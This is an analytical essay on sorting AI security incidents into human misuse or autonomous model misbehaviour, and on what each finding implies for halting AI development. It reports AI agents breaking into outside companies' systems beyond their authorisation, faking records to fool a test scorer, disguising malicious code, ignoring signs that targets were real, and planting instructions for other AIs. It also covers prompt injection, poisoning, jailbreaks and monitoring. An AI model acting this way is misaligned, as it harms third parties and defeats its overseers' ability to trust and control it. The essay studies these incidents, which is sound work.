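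According to OpenAI's technical report, the two companies' incidents were connected on 20 July. OpenAI's responders had saved files from an account that the agents had been using as a staging area on another company's storage service. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after an attacker stole them. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package store. These three matches established that the attacker was OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI publicly named its models the next day.

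Each company held part of the evidence. Hugging Face had a name that belonged to OpenAI's systems, but that could also have meant the intruder had broken into OpenAI. OpenAI had the records of who was running the agents, but until 20 July it had no reason to search them for this attack. The companies made the link four days after the disclosure and nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face. It could have taken much longer if the agents had not set off a separate alarm on 19 July. If the agents had run on a downloaded open-weight model, no developer would have had any records to compare.

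### What remained unsettled until late August

Even when it was known whose models were responsible, an employee or an outsider with stolen access could have directed them. OpenAI said that the models had been trying to pass a test, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record. But outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's account of what its agents had been told to do.

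Finding out what the agents had understood took longer still. On 29 July Fortune reported that the agents may not have thought of their work as cheating. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, studied the agents' instructions and written reasoning and found that the agents had thought of it as cheating. They published on 26 August, 37 days after the two companies had made the link.

Even OpenAI's own records were not fully reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had tried to fool the test's automatic scorer by falsifying part of the record of what they ran. The fakes Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious experiments, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones.

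METR, the testing organisation that two of the investigators came from, wants inquiries of this kind to become routine. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, independent researchers would run the models again in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Finding out whether training produced the behaviour, which matters most for a halt, is part of the slower work. Investigators would have many cases to choose from, since METR had documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions by May 2026.

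The company with the best evidence about an incident's cause may also have the most to lose from the finding. If only autonomous misbehaviour could trigger a halt, a developer would have a strong reason to blame a person or a faulty setting. OpenAI's August account instead called the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", but no rule would have forced the company to halt development because of that admission.

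### The testing incidents at Anthropic

Four questions can help to sort an incident by cause: who set the goal, who chose the target, who knew that the action was unauthorised, and whether removing one person would have prevented the incident. For the 2025 spying campaign, every answer points to the group that ran it. For the Hugging Face intrusion, people set the goal, but the agents chose the target, many of them knew it was out of bounds, and there was no attacker to remove. Other incidents are harder to sort with these questions.

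After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations, the earliest in April. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the access. For up to three months, nobody could sort these incidents by cause because they had not been discovered.

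In each test, Claude had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It was told that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. This was false, because Anthropic and the outside company that ran the tests had misunderstood each other about how the machines were set up. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude didn't have to break out, because it found an open connection. It treated the real systems at the other end as part of the exercise.

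Three different models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
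- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials it then stole. Early on it had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later it concluded that the target was real and had nothing to do with the test, and it stopped.

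Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it admits the line is not sharp. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident tracker with an AI-generated summary, calls them a malfunction caused by misconfiguration. Ahmed quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth as saying that the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do".

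That description fits how the runs began, but it fits what Opus 4.7 did later less well. Even then, a model could know that a system was real without knowing that the attack was unauthorised, since human security testers routinely attack real systems with permission. Anthropic writes that the model carried on because it assumed the company was part of the challenge, though Anthropic describes such reasoning in only two of the four runs. Even with the complete transcripts, Anthropic could not give a simple answer to the third question.

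### The testing incident at the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave seven models internet access for a hacking challenge, so an accidental connection could not explain their unsanctioned actions. It carried out 122 runs with the developers' filters against misuse switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

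The most serious incident was the agent's attempt to get malicious code into a public software project using invented identities. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name. Nobody had instructed it either to deceive people or to avoid doing so.

AISI attributes the behaviour partly to a mistake in its test instructions, which in some runs led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. But the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed to succeed as intended. AISI also described its evidence as mixed on when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

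### Models that someone has deceived, hijacked or poisoned

The operators of the 2025 campaign deceived Claude by telling it that it was doing defensive work. In Anthropic's tests, the testers also led Claude to believe wrongly that its targets were legitimate, but they were mistaken rather than lying. A transcript of Claude's reasoning might look much the same in both cases. To tell them apart, investigators need evidence about the people who wrote the instructions, and an attacker is unlikely to provide it.

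A third party can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the web pages, emails or code it reads as it works, a technique known as prompt injection. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise their emails, one of which contains an order to forward the rest to a stranger. If the agent obeys, the incident is autonomous misbehaviour, because neither the developer nor the user wanted it, but it is also misuse, because a person intended the harm and directed the model towards it.

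The culprit may be an AI system rather than a person. One of AISI's agents tried to plant malicious instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and follow them. If that had worked, the second system would have been directed by an attacker that nobody could have banned or arrested.

Poisoning happens during training, when someone plants bad behaviour in a model through its training data. A backdoor planted this way may stay hidden until long after the saboteur has gone, and the instructions the model was following when it misbehaved will not show who planted it. Searching the training data might help, but a careful saboteur would try to make the harmful examples look ordinary. A developer that finds a model misbehaving for honest users may therefore be unable to tell sabotage from an accident of training.

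### Where the four answers conflict

| Case | Who set the goal? | Who chose the target? | Who knew it was unauthorised? | Would removing one person have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude deceived in 2025 | The operators | The operators | The operators | Yes, counting the group as one person |
| Anthropic's tests | The testers | Claude, by mistake | Not the testers, and the models differed | No, two organisations misunderstood each other |
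| AISI's tests | The testers | The agents | Not the testers, and unclear for the agents | No |
| Hijacked agent | The user, then the attacker | Usually the attacker | The attacker | Yes, but others could repeat the attack |
| Poisoned model | The user, though the saboteur planted a different aim | The saboteur or the model | The saboteur | Only before the training |

A rule based on who set the goal would excuse the models in both sets of tests and the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because people had asked all of them to hack something. A rule based on who chose the target would count all of these cases as autonomous misbehaviour, including the run in which Claude stopped once it understood its mistake.

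Sorting incidents by what the model knew seems fairer, but it would make Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was real, look worse than Mythos 5, which explained the evidence away. Developers should not want models that are good at explaining away such evidence, and a rule that excused these models would reduce the pressure to correct them. Knowledge is also a difficult test to apply in law. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*, an opinion piece by a security company's adviser, points out that criminal offences usually depend on knowledge, intention or recklessness, and that an AI has no legally recognised state of mind. Courts may look instead at what the organisation behind the agent could have foreseen.

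The fourth question is the most useful for deciding about a halt because it is about the remedy, but it would be better to ask whether removing someone would prevent the *next* incident. Removing the person who hijacked an agent would have prevented that incident, yet the agent would still obey the next hidden instruction it came across. Removing a saboteur after training would not repair the poisoned model. By this test, hijacked and poisoned models belong partly with autonomous misbehaviour, even though a person meant the harm.

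### Manheim's four scenarios

David Manheim, who writes about AI risk, uses four imagined cases from 2028 to argue that autonomy is a matter of degree:

1. A financial firm tells a model to trade with the funds it has been given. The model makes money partly through illegal trades that use the firm's private data, and the staff who review its work do not look closely enough to notice.
2. A criminal or hostile group asks a system to plan a way of blackmailing a government, and to present the plan before acting. The system decides to test its idea first and has a stranger abducted. The group knows nothing about this. It drops the plan, shuts down the machine and erases the logs, leaving the victim locked in a room.
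3. A laboratory's safety testers ask a half-trained model to build an autonomous version of itself. It does so, copies itself out of the laboratory and starts gathering resources.
4. The creators of a system tell it to choose its own goals. It follows the instruction, and ends up controlling almost all the world's capital.

The second case is both misuse and misbehaviour. The group wanted to commit a different crime, but removing the group would have saved the victim. The third and fourth cases look most like the popular idea of a rogue AI, yet both begin with a direct instruction that the model carries out. Manheim concludes that autonomy is mostly a distraction when people argue about whether a danger is "really" misuse, and Ngo reached a similar view.

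The scenarios make a good case for a spectrum, but they also show that more autonomy does not always go with more disobedience, so a single line from "the person did it" to "the model did it" is too simple. The ends of the spectrum can still be clear. Banning the group in the second scenario would do some good, while in the fourth, removing any person would not help once the system controls its own money. Investigators were able to sort the 2025 campaign and the Hugging Face intrusion, which are both fairly near the ends. A two-way rule would have most trouble with the cases in between, and Anthropic and AISI reported four of those within weeks of the Hugging Face intrusion.

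### Acting before anyone knows the cause

Responders can take some steps before they know the cause of an incident. When AISI's security team noticed data leaving its systems on 28 July, staff ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour, long before they understood the agents' behaviour. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shut down the agents' message board. These steps make sense whether the intruder is a criminal or a model, and they do little harm. Waiting until the facts are clear can do much more harm. OpenAI let its tests continue after the alert of 27 June, and the agents were attacking Hugging Face two weeks later.

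A halt on training is different because it costs far more and affects future models. If the authorities presume misuse until someone proves otherwise, they will call the police and look for accounts to ban while a faulty model may still be running. That was the natural response on 16 July. Three days later, agents running on a second model broke into OpenAI's own systems.

Presuming autonomous misbehaviour has the opposite drawback. Until the model's developer is identified, a halt would have to cover every developer that might have made it. Suppose there are ten, and that a day's halt is equally disruptive to each. Stopping all ten from 16 to 20 July would have meant 40 lost developer-days. Stopping OpenAI alone from 20 July until the outside investigators reported on 26 August would have meant 37. The first halt is slightly more disruptive and would have begun before anyone knew whether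 a criminal was responsible. It would also allow anyone who could use an agent to conceal their own role to halt the whole industry.

A less disruptive default for those first days is to require every developer to search its own records as soon as a victim reports an attack by unidentified agents. OpenAI might then have found the link before 19 July. Anthropic identified its three incidents the day after it began looking, but it was searching its own tests. Searching the activity of millions of customers would be slower and raise privacy questions.

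Once the model is known, the rule could presume autonomous misbehaviour unless the developer shows that a person directed the harm. The developer has the records, and the presumption would give it a reason to keep good ones. Under the opposite presumption, a company with poor records could avoid a halt because nobody could prove what its model had done. Presuming misbehaviour would harm developers whose models had been misused by someone who hid it well. They might have to stop training for weeks while they looked for proof. The presumption would hardly work for a downloaded open-weight model, since the developer would have no record of what the model was told to do, and a halt would leave every copy running.

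## Whether access controls can contain misuse

Even when investigators can show that a person directed the harm, tighter access controls can substitute for a halt only if they work. They must keep dangerous abilities away from people who would do great harm with them, at least until defenders are ready, though they don't have to work perfectly. In 2026 attackers seem to have gained little from the best-guarded models. But they did a lot of damage with other models, and the abilities of the most capable models keep reaching the public by other routes.

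### The models that almost nobody misused

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They range from espionage and fraud to research that could support biological weapons. The people behind them used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the less capable classes of Claude. Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable classes, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of illicit copying.

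This could mean that the safeguards work, or only that few people had access. For Mythos, limited access is enough to explain the result. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, to the public on 9 June. It suspended both models on 12 June because the US government had barred foreign nationals from using them and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality. Fable returned on 1 July, so the public had it for about nine weeks of the nine months in question. Anthropic also could count only the misuse it had noticed.

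Fable's design may also hide some attempts. When a filter blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Someone who began an attack on Fable could have finished it on Opus and been recorded as an Opus user.

Better evidence comes from what people did when controls stopped them. In apparently the one exception that Anthropic mentions, Zhipu, the Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai, tried to copy Fable's hacking ability but gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Anthropic's filters also blocked a researcher from using its stronger models to plan experiments on bird flu in mammals, so the researcher spent weeks with two of the weakest, which gave mostly clerical help. (Anthropic does not allege that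 the scientists in its biological cases intended harm.) A criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

The safeguards and the decision to withhold release both made a difference, but Zhipu and the bird flu researcher each carried on with less guarded alternatives. Strong controls on the best model protect the public only while the alternatives are not capable enough for the same task.

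The controls on Fable are imperfect too. The government's order in June followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got round the safeguards and had Fable identify several software flaws. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same flaws. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. By the end of June nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But Anthropic thinks making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make successful ones rare and expensive.

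### The damage done with ordinary models

GTG-1002's method of having AI agents do most of an intrusion was new in 2025. By September 2026, it had spread to every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated, from state services to individuals. Free software now gives anyone who downloads it much of what that group had to build. People still chose the targets and reviewed the results, so these intrusions were clear cases of misuse.

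One was an espionage operation that Anthropic links to the Russian state. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The spies took email records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency, along with its registry data on over half a million companies.

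The other large case involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records. They also got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. They broke into one software company and reached the data of about 200 of its customers, and they reached the data of thousands of customers through another. In one theft they collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

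This is far more damage than OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. It is less clear how much of it the attackers could have done without Claude, since ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts. Anthropic also notes that in several of the most serious intrusions, a person directed every step. AI seems to have made these crimes faster and cheaper, which matters a good deal, but such crimes were already possible without it.

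Account bans did not reliably stop misuse. A business that builds Claude into its software gets an access key, a secret code that identifies it to Anthropic. Anyone who steals the key can use Claude at the owner's expense, and the activity appears to be the owner's. One of the ShinyHunters attackers used a stolen key for about three weeks to target other organisations. A political activist working alone used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. In May, Anthropic banned a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude in countries Anthropic does not serve, but the operator was back within days. The platform also began using more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

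Figures on banned accounts are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who work at Anthropic, studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

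The rise may partly reflect better detection, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. They also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, which may not be typical of all those that Anthropic banned. The people Anthropic catches appear to be using Claude for more dangerous work, but the figures cover only those people, so they cannot show whether a larger share of attackers is going undetected.

None of this is a direct argument for halting training, because a halt would have left the attackers' models running. The obvious lesson is to put safeguards like Fable's on more models and check customers more carefully. Anthropic has reached roughly that conclusion about biology. Its filters did little to impede two projects on toxins, because the same work could lead to a painkiller or a poison and a filter cannot reliably detect the user's intent. The company now thinks it can safely offer the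 most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

### How abilities escape from a guarded model

Vetting users works only while the model's abilities stay in that model. One way to copy them into another is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model's safeguards do not carry over. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but an outsider can also collect a model's outputs in bulk without permission. A filter for dangerous requests may not catch this, since the outsider can ask about ordinary programming and reasoning. Anthropic's own research found that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous hacking or biological abilities even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects.

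Anthropic says it has disrupted distillation campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February 2026. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. That campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one large pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in how the public sees them. But in a joint advisory, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA similarly accused Chinese AI companies of a "systematic" effort to distill American models (CyberScoop, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*). Much of the American industry is wary of an excessive crackdown. In a July letter, 235 companies defended open-weight models and called distillation a widely used technique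 that policymakers should not confuse with misappropriation (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

Misuse can also escape access controls when a model's weights are public. Z.ai acknowledged in August that it would lose control of GLM-5.3 once it released the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). When the UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of two earlier Chinese open-weight models, it found that safeguards hardly hindered the tests. One model occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got around the refusals.

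AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with the best closed ones on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the results do not show that either kind of model could break into a well-defended company.

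A later estimate of the gap, from the research group Epoch AI, is a little longer. Its *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the longer estimate does not show that the gap has started to widen.

### Months of lead and months of preparation

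A lead of six months may be plenty or far too little, depending on what defenders have to do with it. Let *L* be the number of months before anyone can download a model that matches today's best closed model at some dangerous task. Let *D* be the number of months that defenders need to prepare for that ability. If defenders start at once, the period in which attackers have the ability and defenders are not ready is:

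*D* − *L* months, or zero if *D* is less than *L*

If *L* is six months and *D* is four, defenders finish two months early, so restricting access to the closed model is enough and misuse gives no reason for a halt. If *D* is instead nine months, there are three months of exposure that no restriction on the closed model can prevent.

Biology may be a much worse case. When he set out Anthropic's position on open-weight models in July, Dario Amodei worried that capable models might help people turn viruses into weapons quickly, while defence against a pandemic takes years even if things go well. If *D* is 24 months and *L* is six, the exposure would last 18 months. But six months is an estimate for hacking, and AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities.

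If *D* is greater than *L*, slower progress at the frontier looks like a way to buy time. Whether it does so depends on who slows down. In May, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by four months in overall ability, or eight points on its index. That implies progress of about two points a month. Assume that both groups have been moving at that speed, and that defenders need six months:

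| Who slows to one point a month | Months until open models match today's best closed model | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 2 |
| Only the developers of closed models | 4 | 2 |
| Everyone | 8 | 0 |

The middle row weakens the case for a few leading companies slowing down alone. Today's best model already exists, and its developer's restraint does not delay others in matching it. The outcome is worse for the next level of ability. If only the leaders slow down, open models catch up with them after eight months, when both are eight points above today's best model. Defenders then have no lead, and their exposure to that new level lasts the full six months.

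This result holds only if the followers can keep up their speed without the leaders. If they rely heavily on distillation, they will slow down when there is nothing better to copy, and the outcome will be closer to the bottom row. Amodei thinks distillation lets Chinese companies build much better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow, which suggests that they do depend on the leaders to some extent. The 235 companies' defence of distillation does not contradict him on this. The case for slowing down over misuse depends largely on how fast the followers would go alone, and nobody has published a good estimate of that.

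The example also assumes that attackers cannot use the closed model while they wait for an open one. This may be roughly true for Fable, but it was false for Opus, because thieves with stolen keys could use the same model as everyone else, so *L* was zero for them.

Defenders also finish at different times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* contrasts a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week, with a hospital, which cannot. A published fix can also help attackers by showing where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. *D* therefore has to include the time a fix takes to reach the last user who matters.

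Some attackers will not need a model as capable as the best closed one. Many of the 2026 victims fell to familiar methods, so a weaker open model might be good enough against badly defended targets. But open models might take longer to catch up than they have so far. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and says its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat them. A company that catches up might also decide not to publish its model's weights, although a state could still use the model.

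The evidence supports relying on access controls to contain hacking in the short term, though the margin is narrow. It is much less reassuring about dangers that take years to prepare for. For those dangers, misuse can be a reason to slow development, provided that the slowdown binds trailing developers as well as leading ones.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In late 2026 the US government responded to a danger of this sort by going beyond access controls and asking AI companies to pause some of their research. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, that they were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help defeat encryption. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the companies had not broken encryption but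 thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat, and the weaknesses did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings. Restricting access is the usual safeguard against misuse, but a mathematical result is even harder to guard than a model, because once it is public, anyone who understands it can use it without the AI that found it.

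The NSA is considering going further, with sweeping restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research at AI companies, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). According to 杨's Chinese summary of the original Reuters story, *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制* (2026), the proposals would require security clearances for people doing sensitive work, limit customers' ability to search for flaws in encryption, and send major discoveries to the NSA for review first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them. Its sources said that Anthropic had paused its research in October and Google in November, and that OpenAI had paused too. VandeHei was less sure that all the companies had complied.

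Fear of misuse was enough for a government to ask companies to stop a line of work, even though nobody is known to have misused the findings and the alarm did not depend on a model misbehaving. The request fell well short of a halt on AI development, because it covered research on one subject and not the training of more capable models. But like the 2012 pause by bird flu researchers, it counts against the idea that misuse can only justify tighter control over users.

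The pause may not have been wise. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security specialist, told Reuters that the NSA's approach would fail because foreign companies could do the same research freely and no country can monopolise mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI argued similarly in their joint statement that delaying legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

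The timing supports them. By one estimate in the Reuters story, Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones, and Anthropic's pause had already lasted nearly two months. Anthropic and OpenAI planned to switch to the newer encryption standards in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will probably take longer, so *D* is very likely greater than *L*. If stealing the result is China's best way to get it, a pause gives defenders more time, because there is less to steal. If Chinese researchers can find it themselves, as two American companies did separately, the pause takes away months in which those companies might have found further weaknesses and warned the people who depend on the encryption.

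## Whether an autonomous failure shows a flaw in the technology

Access controls don't stop a model from misbehaving when nobody has directed it to do harm. In that case, the argument for a halt depends largely on whether other models share the fault. In *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, Sam (2026) describes how the recent testing incidents can be read either as slapdash security at a few companies or as a sign that their models are about to slip out of control. Both readings could be partly right about the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's choices explain much of how its agents' cheating grew into an attack on another company, but the tendency to cheat seems to come from a training method that other leading developers also use.

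### What was unusual about OpenAI's test

In its technical report, OpenAI calls the intrusion an "outlier scenario" and attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assignments.

The impossible tasks clearly mattered. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators think 30 to 40% of the targets have no solution of the intended kind.

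OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' agents can, and the agents that reasoned most were the most likely to join the message board. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some of the training in working with others took place while the first message board was open, so the model had a chance to practise using the board, which OpenAI never meant to teach it.

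Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues say the instructions told each agent to use one particular flaw and warned that it would fail if it used any other method. That rule makes clear how to pass the test, but it does not explicitly order the agents to stay out of other companies' systems.

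Such an order might have helped, because OpenAI later found that a model's instructions and surrounding software strongly affect how often it tries to compromise nearby systems while working on ExploitGym. In a new test, this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the setup OpenAI uses in its products instead of the short, generic instructions it uses for research. This is the best single piece of evidence that the failure was local, but it is preliminary. OpenAI did not name the model it tested, and it attributes the drop to ChatGPT's setup in one part of its report and to that of Codex, its coding tool, in another.

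A hundredfold drop can still leave many attempts. If half of all runs included an attempt under the research setup, the product setup would cut that to 0.5%, or 100 runs in 20,000. Even a small number can matter, since the attack on Hugging Face began with the discoveries of a few agents. The result also shows that the right instructions can suppress the behaviour, but not that the model has lost the tendency.

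OpenAI's monitors are similar evidence. The company already used AI systems to read its models' written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct in many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in this test. OpenAI says its current monitors would have given a day's warning. With that warning, another developer could have avoided the attack by turning on tools it already owned. But detecting misbehaviour does not explain why the model misbehaved.

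### What the models learned in training

OpenAI reviewed records of its models' reasoning during training and found that cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task had both increased over the runs that contributed to the research model. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level overall, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

Two of OpenAI's examples show how training could encourage this. In one, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. In the other, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the page it was using didn't let it set the time. The agent took control of the computer it was working on and changed the time, and was rewarded for that too. Both behaviours are unsurprising when training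 rewards results. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication arose in a similar way, as a side effect of training agents to collaborate through an official tool.

These findings weaken the idea that the July test was a one-off, because the model had already been learning the habits it showed there for weeks. They also suggest that impossible tasks are less unusual than the phrase "outlier scenario" implies. OpenAI admits that its training runs are so large that it is hard to ensure the model can solve every task in the intended way. Impossible tasks also come up in ordinary work, where a user may ask for a file that no longer exists or send an agent to a website that is down.

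GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack is further evidence that the research model's special training was not the whole cause. One Sol agent repeated another agent's attack and ran code on a Hugging Face server. Another copied a small part of a private dataset into a public one. Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents involved, but nobody has published how many of the tens of thousands of agents in the test ran on each model, so it is unclear whether Sol agents were less likely to join. The evidence from Sol is limited because its agents were joining a message board that the research model's agents had set up, and both models came from the same company.

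Evidence from other companies is more useful here. Anthropic's models and those tested by the UK's AI Security Institute also took unsanctioned actions, though in some of those cases the testers had misled the model. Wijk and colleagues report that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. AI Beat's *What RLHF Actually Recruits* summarises a test in which ten frontier models could pursue a goal by following the rules or by taking a forbidden shortcut. They took the shortcut 5.1% of the time, and the biggest trigger was finding the permitted route blocked. This supports OpenAI's view of what triggered its agents' behaviour, and suggests that the same trigger affects other developers' models.

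Models also differed a lot on the same test. Google's Gemini Flash and Pro accounted for two-thirds of the violations, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. If all frontier training inevitably produced this behaviour to the same degree, the results should have been more alike. But GPT-5.5's clean record is less reassuring given what later OpenAI models did in July, when they had much harder tasks and much more time.

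Both sides' points fit into the earlier example of updating on evidence. The claim there was that developers cannot keep models of this class within their instructions, and an autonomous incident at a careless developer raised its probability from 20% to only about 29%. OpenAI's case belongs near that figure. If the reports from other companies are twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, they would raise the probability further, to about 44%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why someone can accept nearly everything OpenAI's critics say about its carelessness and still be more worried about other models than before.

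### Whom the agents were trying to fool

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had the answers and were trying to get them past the scorer, which makes it hard to see the attack as a simple search for answers. Of the 100 agents whose entry into the attack the investigators studied, 97 showed some interest in the scorer, 89 showed some interest in solutions or other agents' records, and only 21 mentioned helping the group.

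None of this was necessary. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the agents had found the answer, so they could have submitted it and received full marks. OpenAI describes this as a failed case of metagaming, in which a model tries to get a better result by reasoning about how its trainers or testers will grade it.

The agents often reasoned about how to get past automatic security checks, but they rarely seemed to aim to deceive people. Some of the clearest exceptions were agents that wrote harmless-sounding descriptions for malicious changes to Hugging Face's code. This is deception, but it is very different from a plan to mislead OpenAI's staff about the models' goals.

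Concern for their own scores does not fully explain the agents' behaviour either, because some agreed to risk or end their own runs so that others could learn more about the scorer. One of these agents had a large budget left, and the others urged it to sacrifice itself. Agents also deferred too readily to one another's messages. One stopped because it recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. When another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. This looks like a specific fault in how OpenAI trained its agents to cooperate, and the company is now training them to distrust unauthorised instructions.

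Some agents refused. One read about the attack on the board and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another called it hacking and decided against it. So the same training did not make every agent behave the same way, and the models retained some of what OpenAI had taught them about ethics. But over 90% of the agents on the board joined in, so a safeguard that depended on each agent's ethical judgment would have failed badly.

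Wijk and colleagues could not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. These questions are among the most important in deciding whether to halt AI development, but the researchers' agreement with OpenAI did not cover them. They also could not run the research model themselves, and OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the model. Nearly everything the public knows about the role of training therefore comes from OpenAI.

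Their finding about deception is also less certain than the finding about the scorer. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from giving outsiders access. They say this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

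### Reward-seeking in other models

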